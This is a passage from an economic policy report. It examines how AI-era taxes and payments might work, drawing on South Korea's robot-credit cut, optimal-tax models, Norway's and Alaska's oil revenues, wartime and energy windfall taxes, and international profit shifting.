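Lower prices from AI would make the $10,300 go further only if the $60 trillion is the number of dollars people would actually earn. If it measures output at today's prices, it already includes the gain from cheaper goods, and $10,300 would buy on average what it buys now. Supporters often say that AI would make things so cheap that a small payment would go a long way, but this may count the same gain twice.

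Even then, how far the money goes depends on what people need to buy. AI can make more of most things, but not more land. In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy with a fixed resource such as land, the owners of that resource receive a constant share of output. When output doubles, so does the rent on land, although the amount of land hasn't changed.

Suppose someone now spends $24,000 a year, $6,000 on the land under their home and $18,000 on everything else, and AI cuts the price of everything else by 80%. The $18,000 falls to $3,600. If land costs the same as before, they need $9,600 a year, and a payment of $10,300 covers it. If the rent on land doubles, they need $15,600, and the payment is too small.

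Anyone bidding for land would compete with the owners of capital. Average income in this economy would be about $176,000 a person, so someone living on the payment would have about 6% of the average. They might get by because people without jobs don't have to live near work. Land far from cities is cheap, and robots could build on it. How much people would mind moving there depends partly on status, which the report discusses later.

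A tax on land would help more directly. Altman's 2021 plan includes a 2.5% land tax, which would raise $750 billion on $30 trillion of land. That is about $2,200 a person, more than twice the Sanders payment. Actual revenue would be lower because the tax would reduce land prices, just as an equity tax reduces share prices. But revenue would rise with rents, so the payments would grow as land became more expensive.

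## What happens when governments tax robots and other automation?

The payments calculated above depend on companies buying about as many robots and building about as many data centres after the tax as before. Economists can partly test whether they would, because governments often change how heavily they tax the machines companies buy. South Korea has probably come closest to a robot tax, by cutting a subsidy.

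### South Korea's smaller subsidy

Since 2002 South Korea has given companies a corporate income tax credit for part of what they spend on automation equipment. In August 2017 the new government announced a smaller credit, which newspapers treated as a tax on robots. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, reported that the change might slow automation. In 2018 the credit fell from 5% to 3% of the equipment's price for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, but stayed at 7% for small firms. Korea was still subsidising robots, but less generously. The government mainly wanted to make taxes fairer to small companies.

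*Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) compares robot installations in the same industries in Korea and Japan from 2014 to 2021. After Korea's tax reform, Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than the comparison with Japan would predict.

The drop in robot purchases was very large for such a small change in cost. A firm that spent $100,000 on robots lost $2,000 of tax credit. For a medium-sized firm, the credit and the ordinary deductions for wear and tear had together been worth about $24,500, so the net cost rose from roughly $75,500 to $77,500, or 2.6%. If the cut in the credit alone explains the drop, each 1% increase in the cost of a robot reduced purchases by more than 10%.

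The credit cut was probably not the only cause of the drop. Korean installations began to fall in 2017, when firms should have been hurrying to buy before the credit shrank. The government also raised the profits tax on the largest companies in 2018, and the comparison with Japan includes them. The estimate also has a wide margin of error, from a drop of about 3% to one of about 50%.

Braun and co-authors also followed about 2,500 Korean firms, matching those that lost part of the credit with similar firms that did not. Relative to the others, the affected firms' investment fell by nearly 3% of their assets a year. The average firm invested about 6% of its assets a year, so the fall was close to half of normal investment. Kang, Lee and Quach, who studied the same reform in 2024, found in tax returns that almost a quarter of large manufacturers claimed the credit, and about one small manufacturer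 in twenty. If a quarter of the affected firms would have claimed it in a given year, and only those firms cut investment, each would have had to cut it by about 11% of its assets. A $2,000 change on a $100,000 purchase seems too small to explain that, so part of the fall probably came from other changes in the same package, such as a smaller credit for safety equipment.

Other researchers have also found that firms respond strongly to small tax changes, such as faster write-offs for equipment. Under Korean tax rules, an immediate deduction of 40% would be worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, slightly less than the credit Korean firms lost. Eichfelder and colleagues (2023), whom Braun cites, found that ending such a scheme cut investment by 17% to 20%. Zwick and Mahon (2017) found that raising the immediate deduction by 20 percentage points increased investment in eligible equipment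 by 10% to 17%. However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find large effects, and correcting for this shrinks the estimated influence of taxes on business decisions.

Nearly all of the fall in Korean investment came from firms short of money, which the study identified by their size and age. Their investment fell by about 5% of assets, while investment at larger and older firms did not fall. Zwick and Mahon found a similar pattern in the United States, where firms short of money responded 1.5 to 2.6 times as strongly as others. A credit paid in the year of purchase helps a young firm buy a machine that an established firm could have paid for without the credit.

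### Did the Korean firms hire people instead?

On average, the affected Korean firms raised employment by about 2% relative to the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that affected firms increased employment. In the 2026 version, only the firms with enough money did so, by about 4%. Kang, Lee and Quach found a 3.8% rise at firms with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million).

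These jobs seem to have paid less than the existing ones. The firms with enough money employed 4% more people, but their payrolls rose by only about 1%, and Kang, Lee and Quach found that earnings per worker fell.

Sales and profits also rose at the firms with enough money. Braun takes this as a sign that the old credit had led them to buy robots they did not need. That is possible in South Korea, which had about 1,000 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, compared with a world average of 141. But losing a subsidy does not usually make a company more profitable, and total investment at these firms did not fall, so something else may have been helping them.

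Evidence from Japan points the other way. In *Robots on Sale*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) found that firms eligible for a tax credit on equipment bought more robots. They also found that firms that installed robots did not shrink their workforce at first, and that one to three years later these firms employed more people and sold more. But companies often buy robots because they expect to grow, so some of these firms might have hired more people anyway.

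Curtis and colleagues (2021) found that the US factories that benefited most from faster tax write-offs bought more equipment and hired more people, but did not raise wages. Hirvonen and colleagues (2022), cited by Braun, found that Finnish firms used a subsidy for new technology mainly to make new kinds of products, not to replace workers.

These results can all be true. A cheaper machine replaces people in the tasks it can do, but it also cuts the firm's costs, so the firm may sell more and need extra people for its other tasks. Employment at the firm rises if it adds more jobs than the machine replaces. But a firm that expands may take customers from rivals, which may then cut jobs, so studies that compare firms cannot show whether the country as a whole gained jobs.

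### America's tilt towards machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that American companies automate too much because the country taxes labour far more heavily than capital. Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* puts the effective tax rate on labour above 28.5%. Tax Foundation's critical response, *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, summarises the same research as finding a 25% rate on labour over 40 years, and a rate on equipment, software and buildings of 15% in the 1990s and about 5% in the past 20 years. The gap between labour and capital is wide on either labour figure.

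For simplicity, this example adds each tax to the cost. With a 25% tax on labor, a person who would do a task for $100 costs an employer $125. With a 5% tax on machines, a machine that costs $110 to supply costs the employer $115.50. The employer saves $9.50 by choosing the machine, even though it uses $10 more of the economy's resources than the person would. The government collects $5.50 instead of $25. If both taxes were 15%, the person would cost $115 and the machine $126.50, so the employer would hire the person.

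Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving to the best taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by 4.02%, or more than six million jobs in a country with about 160 million. The labour share would rise by only 0.78 percentage points, a small fraction of its decline since 1960.

The best taxes on labour and capital would also bring automation to the right level without a robot tax. A separate tax on automation makes sense only if Congress cannot change the main taxes that far. In that case, more modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14% to 1.96%, and Acemoglu and colleagues would add a tax on automation. They reason that the tasks only just worth automating save employers very little but put people out of work. They also found that cutting taxes on labour would have raised employment far more than the cuts to capital taxes between 2000 and 2018 did.

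The Tax Foundation objects that the argument ignores what people do after a machine takes over their task. A supermarket worker replaced by a self-checkout machine may move on to something more useful. This is a good objection as long as other jobs are easy to find.

### Why models recommend a small robot tax, or none

To choose a tax rate, economists use models that include both the harm from lost investment and the help to workers. *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (Nakatani and Miyamoto, 2026) fits such a model to the United States. In the model, robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled workers more productive, and the richest 1% of people own all the capital. The paper makes the robots 50% more productive, then searches for the best long-run rate of each tax while leaving the others unchanged. The last column gives the gain as an equivalent rise in everyone's spending.

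| Tax | Starting rate | Best rate | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income from capital | 2.2% | 0% | 0.13% |
| Robots | 0% | 0% | none |
| Unskilled wages | 18.4% | 12.2% | 0.16% |
| Spending | 5.3% | 3.8% | 0.33% |

The robot tax does badly because it discourages investment, as in Chamley's and Judd's models. In this model, owners want a return of about 6% a year for waiting, and a robot loses 15% of its value a year, so it has to earn about 22% of its price each year. A yearly tax of 1% of the robot's value raises that to about 23%. If wages stayed the same, firms would then use about 8% fewer robots per unskilled worker.

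The tax would also raise little money. Robots earn only 4% of income in the model, so together they are worth less than a fifth of a year's income. A 1% tax on their value would bring in less than 0.2% of income.

The finding that the best robot tax is zero also depends on how Nakatani and Miyamoto measure welfare. They add up each group's percentage gain, weighted by the number of people in the group, so a 1% gain for a skilled worker counts as much as a 1% gain for an unskilled one. In their model, a low robot tax makes unskilled workers better off, and a government that cared most about them would choose one. The best tax on capital income is also zero when the model starts from a capital income tax of only 2.2%, but it becomes positive when Nakatani and Miyamoto assume that capital and labour start with the same rate.

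The model also describes only the long run, after everyone has adjusted, but a person who loses a job at 55 may never adjust. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) therefore studied the transition and concluded that a government should tax robots while people trained for routine jobs are still working and cannot move to other jobs. Once those people retire, the best robot tax is zero, because younger people can choose careers with the robots in mind.

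Thuemmel (2023) also found that taxing robots in the United States would raise welfare, but only slightly, and that both the best tax and the gain become negligible as robots get cheaper. Costinot and Werning (2023) showed that the best robot tax may shrink as automation spreads. The tax helps by raising the pay of people who compete with robots. As robots take over more work, fewer of those people remain, and more of the economy depends on the taxed machines.

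### Taxing AI while some jobs remain

Models of AI taxes differ from models of robot taxes mainly in which workers the machines replace. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, taxing AI becomes worthwhile once AI has pushed the earning power of cognitive workers, such as lawyers, far enough below that of manual workers, such as plumbers. The paper describes this as the point at which cognitive workers consider manual jobs, although people in the model cannot switch between the two types of work. The government then wants to help lawyers without leading plumbers to cut their hours to qualify for the same help. More AI would make this harder by lowering lawyers' pay further, so that a plumber could match a lawyer's income with even fewer hours.

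For that reason the government should tax AI and subsidise ordinary machines and manual work. Paying everyone a basic income does not change the conclusion. The theory gives no tax rate, and it assumes that AI will learn legal work well before robots learn plumbing. If robots caught up, the pay gap between lawyers and plumbers would no longer be a good reason to tax AI.

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ask who could compensate the people AI replaces. Their model has three kinds of worker. Pay falls for workers AI can replace, such as translators. Pay for engineers and others who can build AI rises faster than the economy grows. Pay for everyone else, such as doctors and teachers, rises at the same rate as the economy.

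If a single company controls AI, its profits early on are too small for a tax on them to compensate the translators. Suppose a million translators each earn $50,000, and AI has just become able to do their work for 4% less. The company charges 2% less than the old wage, keeps the other 2% as profit, and replaces 5% of the workers. It earns $1,000 on each of 50,000 jobs, or $50 million. All one million workers now earn $1,000 less, including those who moved to other work, so they lose $1 billion. Taxing away the company's entire profit would cover 5% of that loss.

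Jackson and Kanik find that the government must therefore also tax the engineers at first. As AI improves, the company's profits grow until a tax on them is enough to keep the replaced workers at their old standard of living. If several companies compete and there are no unusual profits to tax, the money has to keep coming from the engineers as AI improves.

The tax on engineers also depends on how much the government wants to help the people AI replaces. If it only wants to restore their old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls, because a growing economy makes the same sum easier to raise. If it wants them to share equally in the growth, the rate must keep rising. Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same hours however heavily the government taxes them, so a real government would find it harder to raise this money from engineers.

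### When few jobs remain

The job gains in the Korean study depend on robots and people costing nearly the same for some tasks, so that a 2% difference in price can change which one a firm chooses. When AI does a $100 job for $5, the costs are too far apart for a tax of that size to change the choice. If most work were like that, a tax on automation could raise money but could do little for employment.

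Other protections that softened the effects of earlier automation would weaken too. Doorley and colleagues (2023), whose work Bastani and Waldenström review, studied 14 European countries from 2006 to 2018. Robots lowered the hourly pay and employment of the groups most exposed to them, but barely changed household income inequality. Most households had other earnings, and taxes and benefits offset some of the remaining loss. These protections would help less if AI replaced both earners in a household and reduced the wage taxes that fund benefits.

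Opponents of such taxes also rely on past experience. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) rejects robot and token taxes and calls for Korea to restore its investment credit to 10%. It argues that savings from automation have always come back as higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that spending that money creates other jobs. History supports this argument, but only as long as AI cannot also do the new jobs.

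The evidence on investment is more useful for an economy where AI does most work, because it does not depend on workers. Companies buy fewer machines when machines cost more, and companies short of cash cut back most. Many AI developers are also short of cash, so a tax on chips, paid before the chips bring in any income, would probably hurt them more than a later tax on profits. Nvidia could pay either tax out of its existing profits.

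The Korean estimates are a poor guide to the size of the effect, though. They compare taxed firms with untaxed ones, and some of the lost investment may have moved to the untaxed firms. Less investment could shift this way under a tax on every firm, so the national loss could be smaller than estimated. In the long run, the loss could be larger if robots built most new robots and the tax accumulated with each generation.

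A robot tax would also raise far more money if AI did most work. If computing hardware and robots earned 90% of income, in line with what Growiec and colleagues expect, and still returned 22% of their price each year, they would be worth about four times annual income. The 1% robot tax that raises less than 0.2% of income in Nakatani and Miyamoto's model would then raise about 4%. In the $60 trillion economy used for the payments above, that is around $2.5 trillion, or $7,200 for each American, before any fall in investment. A tax that large would be a general tax on capital, and the models in which the best rate is small or temporary would no longer apply, because the rate in those models is chosen to protect wages.

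It would also cost the government less than it does today to remove the tax bias towards machines that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo describe, without taxing robots. Abolishing federal taxes on wages and pensions today would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or nearly 14% of American national income. In the $60 trillion economy, where people earn only 10% of income, abolishing federal taxes on their earnings would cost about $1.5 trillion, or 2.5%. Employers would then pay no federal tax for hiring a person in the few jobs where people were still worth hiring.

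## Have governments taxed a few very profitable firms before?

South Korean firms bought far fewer robots after the government cut a tax credit by two percentage points. But oil companies have kept investing off the coast of Norway under a 78% tax rate. They can afford to because Norway covers most of the cost of an oil field as well as taking most of the profit.

### Norway's 78%

Oil companies in Norway pay the ordinary company tax of 22% and a special tax of 71.8%, according to *The petroleum tax system* on Norwegian Petroleum, an official information site. A company subtracts its ordinary tax before working out the special one, so on $100 of profit it pays $22, then $56 (71.8% of the remaining $78), and keeps $22. The site gives a figure of about 374 billion kroner for petroleum taxes in 2025, or roughly $6,500 for each Norwegian.

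Since 2022, companies have deducted the full cost of an investment immediately when calculating the special tax (Norwegian Petroleum, *Fundamental regulatory principles*). This makes the special tax a version of the cash-flow tax described earlier, so a project worth building without the tax is still worth building with it. Once it has also deducted the cost in calculating its ordinary tax, a company bears $220 million of the cost of a $1 billion platform and keeps 22% of the income.

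*Excess Profit Taxes*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022), describes Norway's special tax on oil and gas. The tax covers all of a company's oil and gas business in the country and nothing else, so a dry well reduces the tax on a productive one. From 2005 the state even sent cash to companies that had explored for oil but had no profits to deduct the cost from. Such refunds would be awkward to give AI firms. Norwegian voters put up with them, but the special tax had by then been raising money for thirty years.

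The high rate does make companies careless about costs, since each dollar they waste costs them only 22 cents.

The petroleum money goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which was worth 22,683 billion kroner in June 2026 (Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*). The government aims to spend, on average, no more than the return it expects from the fund after inflation, which it now puts at 3% a year. Between 1998 and 2025 the fund earned 4.3% a year after inflation and costs (Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*). In January 2026 Shepparton News put the fund's value at $385,000 per Norwegian. Three percent of that is $11,550 a year, compared with the $10,300 a person left by a 30% tax on AI firms in the earlier calculation. Norway spends the money on public services and pensions and doesn't pay it directly to citizens.

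The fund now depends much more on share prices than on oil. In the first half of 2026 its investments gained 1,753 billion kroner, while new money added 89 billion. It owns shares in about 7,100 companies, 1.5% of each listed company on average, and may not hold more than 10% of any company except property companies (Norges Bank Investment Management's *Current market value*). If it owns 1.5% of Nvidia, its share of Nvidia's profit in autumn 2026 was about $3.9 billion a year, or $700 for each Norwegian. The Sanders fund would hold half of each large AI company and little else. A government that collected its tax in cash could spread the money across the whole economy, as Norway does, and would lose much less in a crash in AI shares.

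### Alaska's yearly cheque

Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident since 1982. The money comes from its Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline across the state. They amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties into the fund. Royalties are payments for oil that the state owns, so Alaska didn't need a new tax.

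Alaska's 2026 Permanent Fund dividend is $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). Sabbatini (2026) reported in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* that the extra $200 came from oil revenue that rose because of the Iran war. The other $1,000 matches the 2025 dividend, which was the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation.

Until 2016 a formula set Alaska's dividend at about half of the fund's realised earnings, averaged over five years. After oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. The constitution protects the money in the fund but doesn't give anyone a right to the dividend. Since 2017 legislators have set the dividend in budget negotiations, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on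 Oct. 3* (2024). For 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed roughly $3,900 and legislators approved $1,000, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years.

The dividend proposed by Alaska Governor Mike Dunleavy would have cost about $2.7 billion. The state's education and health departments together cost $2.5 billion, according to figures in Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The Permanent Fund, then worth $83 billion, pays for 50 to 60% of state operations. State law lets legislators draw about 5% of its value each year, or $4.15 billion, which is about $6,000 for each dividend recipient. The $1,000 dividend used a sixth of that amount.

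Alaska has no income tax and no statewide sales tax, so schools and cheques compete for the same money. A country whose wage tax revenue had shrunk would be in a similar position. The Sanders bill would leave Congress to choose between cheques and services. A government that wanted the cheques to last would have to give them the same legal protection as the fund.

The dividend doesn't seem to have stopped people working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before 1982. Overall employment was no different, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. People spend the dividend locally, which creates some jobs and may hide a small fall in the number of people who want to work. The dividend is only $1,000 or $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on, so we can learn little from this result about a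 payment meant to replace wages. It would also matter much less if people stopped working in an economy where AI did most of the work.

### Normal profit in two world wars

Norway and Alaska charge for oil, which is easy to identify. Governments that taxed excess profits in the two world wars had to decide how much profit was normal. Denmark started in 1915 with a tax, known as the stew tax, on firms that sold food to Germany. Hebous and colleagues count 22 countries that adopted an excess profits tax early in the First World War. Britain's tax reached a rate of 80% and raised 32% of government revenue in 1918, or 4.5% of GDP.

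Governments defined normal profit as either what a company had earned before the war or a fixed return on its capital, usually between 5 and 10%. In 1918 the United States calculated a tax under each definition, and companies paid the larger one. The first took 80% of any increase over prewar profits. The second exempted profit up to $3,000 plus 8% of capital, taxed profit above that at 30% until it reached 20% of capital, and taxed the rest at 65%.

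The capital version was easy to abuse. A company that earned $3 million on $10 million of capital owed about $1 million. If its accountants could justify valuing its capital at $15 million, it owed about $540,000. Tax Notes describes a Treasury study that found large corporations doing this, while small firms, which had less room to adjust their accounts, paid relatively more. Even so, the taxes raised far more than the ordinary corporate income tax during the war, according to the Federal Reserve's *Tapering off of Excess Profits taxation after World War I* (1945).

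| Year of income | Excess and war profits taxes | Ordinary corporate income tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1917 | $1.64 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 1918 | $2.51 billion | $0.65 billion |
| 1919 | $1.43 billion | $0.74 billion |
| 1920 | $0.99 billion | $0.64 billion |
| 1921 | $0.34 billion | $0.37 billion |

Congress cut the rates after the war, which explains part of the fall, and a recession in 1920–21 did much of the rest.

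In the Second World War, companies could choose whichever definition of excess profit gave them the lower tax. *Excess Profits Taxation and the Taxpayer*, a 1943 article by Douglas, an adviser to American manufacturers, gives the allowance for capital as 8% of the first $5 million, falling in steps to 5% of anything above $200 million. Railways owned so much capital that they paid low rates even though their earnings had risen greatly. Nvidia owns little capital for its size, so the same allowance would exempt little of its profit. Even on $200 billion of capital, it would have exempted less than 4% of the company's yearly profit at the pace of autumn 2026.

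The US excess profits tax reached 95% during World War II, or 85.5% after a credit that companies could claim after the war. Keith and Brown, in *The Impact and Burden of Wartime Corporation Taxes*, estimated that the tax would supply two thirds of all corporate tax for 1942. Companies' after-tax profits had still risen from $4 billion in 1939 to more than $7 billion.

Keith and Brown, who were Treasury economists, also worried about waste. At the 81% effective rate of 1942, a dollar of advertising cost a company 19 cents after tax, and the goodwill it bought would last into peacetime, when the company expected lower taxes. An AI firm under a temporary tax at that rate would have the same reason to bring forward research and hiring. The wartime government could limit the damage in ways that a peacetime government cannot. It controlled prices, so companies could not easily pass the tax on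 to customers, and it bought over half of the country's output, so part of the tax was money it had paid the companies itself.

Claude Kitchin, who chaired the tax-writing committee of the House of Representatives, wanted to make the First World War tax permanent, partly to check monopolies, but Congress repealed it in 1921. Hodge's *The History of Excess Profits Taxes* recounts that in 1945 Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson urged Congress to repeal the tax's Second World War successor immediately, saying that "normal profits and excessive profits look alike". The Senate Finance Committee's *The Revenue Bill of 1945* estimated that repeal would cost $2.6 billion for 1946. The government was then expecting a deficit of $30 billion for the fiscal year. Businesses had accepted the tax because of the war, and politicians gave it up when the war ended. A tax meant for an AI economy would have no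 such end date, so it would need lasting support.

### Britain's privatised utilities

Britain's Labour government taxed about thirty companies in 1997, all of them utilities and similar businesses that the previous government had privatised. Labour argued that the public had sold them too cheaply. The tax took 23% of the difference between what each company turned out to be worth and its sale price, V. The law valued a company at nine times its average yearly profit, P, in its first four years in private hands, so

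tax = 0.23 × (9P − V).

Suppose the government sold a company for £1 billion and the company then earned £200 million a year. The law valued it at £1.8 billion, £800 million more than the sale price, so the tax was £184 million.

This works out as an excess profits tax, though it looks like a tax on value. Over the four years the company earned 4P, and the formula equals 51.75% of the part of 4P above four ninths of V. So companies kept a normal return of about 11% a year on the sale price and lost just over half of the rest. The US Supreme Court relied on this equivalence in 2013, when it let an American owner of one of the companies credit the British tax against its US tax.

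The tax raised about £5.2 billion, roughly £90 for each person in Britain, and the government spent most of it on a welfare-to-work programme for the unemployed. The companies could do little to avoid it because their pipes and wires were in Britain and the tax was based on past profits. But the shareholders who paid were not always the ones who had gained, since many of the original buyers had sold at a profit years before.

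A similar tax on AI firms could not be based on a sale price. The closest equivalent to Labour's argument is that the developers trained their models on people's work without paying for it, but nobody knows what that work was worth.

### Energy companies after 2022

In October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up the price of gas, the EU told its members to tax the extra profits of fossil fuel companies. It defined normal profit as a company's average for 2018 to 2021 plus 20%. Governments had to tax profits above that at 33% or more in 2022 or 2023, or adopt an equivalent measure.

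The EU expected these taxes to raise €25 billion, and its members had collected €26.15 billion by mid-2024, according to the Tax Foundation, which opposes them. Agence Europe's *Energy price crisis* reported that later payments could bring the total to €28.7 billion. The €26.15 billion was less than 8% of the €340 billion that governments spent on help with energy bills.

Palanský and Tuinsma (2026), in *Taxing windfall profits in the energy sector*, calculate that the tax could have raised €73.8 billion. They work for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance. Their figure assumes that every country taxed both years and included electricity companies, which the EU dealt with separately. Italy, the Netherlands and Poland supplied 72% of the money collected. Germany raised €113 million, while Palanský and Tuinsma thought it could have raised €15.7 billion. Most of the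 gap probably comes from what governments chose to tax.

Companies do avoid some windfall tax. Using confidential Czech tax records on 32 energy multinationals, Palanský and Tuinsma compared each company's profit in a country with its sales, staff and property there. Where a windfall tax applied, companies reported about €1.60 less profit for every €100 expected from their activity there. That effect is small, but Czech revenue fell far short of the forecast. The government expected its 60% windfall tax to raise 85 billion koruna for 2023, and it raised 39 billion at most. A disproportionate share came from ČEZ, the state-owned power company. The private group EPH reportedly moved part of its energy trading to Switzerland, which is easier than moving a power station.

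The EU's definition would be harsh on AI developers because it set normal profit at zero for any company that had lost money on average in the base years. Anthropic lost money for years while it built its models, so under the same rule all of its first profits would count as a windfall, even if they only made up for those losses.

Britain, which had left the EU, set its own levy on oil and gas producers. The Centre for Progressive Policy's *Funding fair growth* reports that it raised £5 billion in its first year, as forecast. The levy began at 25% in May 2022 and had risen to 38% by November 2024, and the government has moved its end date from 2028 to 2029 and then to 2030. With the 40% that producers already paid, the total is now 78%, the same as Norway's. Norway has kept its rate at 78% since 1992, so a company planning a field there that will produce for thirty years knows roughly how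 much of its profit it will keep. Companies in Britain have had to guess because the levy's rate and end date have changed so often.

It is still unclear how much investment the levies have discouraged. The Tax Foundation argues that they have discouraged some, including in renewable energy, but Britain's fields were already running down, so the effect of its levy is hard to isolate. The best study is of a different measure, the EU's cap on the revenue of electricity companies whose costs had not risen. *The effectiveness and distributional consequences of excess profit taxes or windfall taxes* (2023), from the German research institute ZEW, estimated that the cap could raise €106 billion at 2022 prices. ZEW's later *Excess Profits Tax in Times of Crisis Falls Short of Expectations* found that it raised considerably less than governments had hoped and distorted the market slightly.

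These taxes have also lasted longer than the emergencies that prompted them. Spain, Hungary and the Czech Republic extended their energy taxes before ending them, and several countries now tax banks in the same way. Romania made its bank tax permanent in 2026. Investors can cite these cases as reasons to doubt a government that calls an AI windfall tax temporary.

### Oil companies and AI firms

The 30% tax on AI firms in the earlier example would raise 13.5% of national income. Britain's tax in 1918 raised 4.5%, and Norway's petroleum taxes raised about 7% in 2025. But in 2022, when gas prices soared, the Norwegian state's income from petroleum, including income from its own stakes in the fields, was roughly a fifth of GDP.

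But Norway owns the oil, and companies need its permission to drill. A company that dislikes the tax can leave only by giving up its field, which another company will probably take. Even owning the resource doesn't guarantee that a tax will survive, as Australia found when its mining companies campaigned against one (see *Would the owners block the tax?*). AI firms need no comparable permission from a government. A data centre can't move once it is built, but the next one can be built elsewhere, and much of the profit comes from chip designs and models that a company can assign to a foreign subsidiary. Hebous and colleagues regard this as the main change since the world wars, when companies had fewer such assets to move. They suggest taxing multinationals on their worldwide excess profit and dividing that profit among countries by where the customers are, since customers are much harder to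 move.

Norway also taxes oil as a separate business and sets the price of much of the oil for tax purposes, so a company can't hide profit by selling cheaply to its own refinery abroad. This approach partly suits AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia do little besides AI, and developers publish token prices that officials could use to check sales between companies in the same group. Google would be harder to tax this way because it uses its models to improve a search engine that earns money from advertising, and that use has no market price.

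Governments can still choose when to introduce a tax on AI firms. Alaska set up its fund in 1976, before the oil money arrived. Norway introduced its special tax in 1975, four years after its first field began producing and soon after the oil price had quadrupled. Companies kept investing anyway, and the deductions and the steady rate since 1992 seem to have mattered more than the late start. A new tax on Nvidia would also come late, because the company already makes enormous profits and its shareholders paid prices that reflected them. AI developers are closer to Alaska's position in 1976, before the large profits arrive. Anthropic's computing bill for the next year is about as large as its revenue, so a Norwegian-style tax would probably collect nothing from it in the first year, and the government might have to send it a refund.

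## Could the firms or their owners move out of reach, and which countries would collect?

Norway can tax oil profits at 78% partly because companies cannot move the oil fields abroad. An AI firm can shift its profits and build its next data centre abroad, and its owners can move too.

### Profits

A company can shift profit to a low-tax country by moving the ownership of an idea there. Suppose an AI firm makes $10 billion a year in profit from customers in a country with a 25% profits tax. If a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax owns the model, the subsidiary can charge the rest of the group $9 billion a year to use it. The firm then owes $250 million on the $1 billion left in the first country and $450 million on the $9 billion in the second. Its total tax falls from $2.5 billion to $700 million without any engineers, chips or customers moving.

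Tax law requires companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. That rule works for steel, which has a market price, but nobody sells a leading AI model outright, so tax officials have little to compare the $9 billion with.

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* (Gidron, Wier and Zucman) estimates that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023. That was 34% of the profits they booked outside their home countries and about 7% of all corporate profits. The shifting cost governments 7.6% of their corporate tax revenue. *Global Profit Shifting of Multinational Companies* (Fuest, Greil and colleagues, 2025) uses reports from more than 3,600 companies on their business in each country to estimate that governments lose more than $150 billion in tax a year.

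Gidron and colleagues detect profit shifting by comparing profits with wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign companies reported about €800 of profit for every €100 of wages, and local companies reported about €50, so they count the other €750 as shifted. This method would fail if AI did most of the work, because even a firm that shifted no profit might pay hardly any wages.

American companies booked more than half of their foreign profits in havens in 2018, but only 41% in 2023. Over the same period, the share for other countries' companies rose from 27% to 31%. The United States had cut its corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and begun taxing some foreign income, so its companies had less to gain from using havens. A new tax on AI firms could increase that gain again. Moving a dollar of profit from a 21% country to a 15% country saves 6 cents, but if the first country adds a 30% tax on AI firms'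 profits, the same move saves 36 cents.

The home country can avoid this by taxing its firms' profits wherever they book them. Firms might then try to change their home country, usually by merging with a smaller foreign company. Under a 2004 American law, the merged company in most cases still counts as American if the American firm's old shareholders own at least 80% of it. The law doesn't cover a new AI firm that starts abroad.

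### The 15% minimum tax

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed that companies with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran the negotiations on these rules, known as Pillar Two. The low-tax country can collect the missing tax itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group does business can.

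In the example above, the minimum tax adds 10% to the 5% that the firm pays on its $9 billion.

| Minimum tax | Tax on the $10 billion | Saved by shifting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 15% | $1.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 25% | $2.5 billion | Nothing |

Low-tax countries have chosen to collect the money themselves. Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Next year's sum is about €900 for each person in Ireland. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes Guernsey's treasury lead as saying that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. Most companies evidently stay despite a 15% rate, but the money goes to the haven, not to the countries where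 the firms' customers or former workers live.

The United States withdrew from Pillar Two after President Trump took office in January 2025, and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-up taxes, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that the other countries gave way and exempted groups with an American parent from both cross-border rules for financial years starting in 2026 or later. Only the United States qualified for the exemption when the OECD announced the deal, according to RSM.

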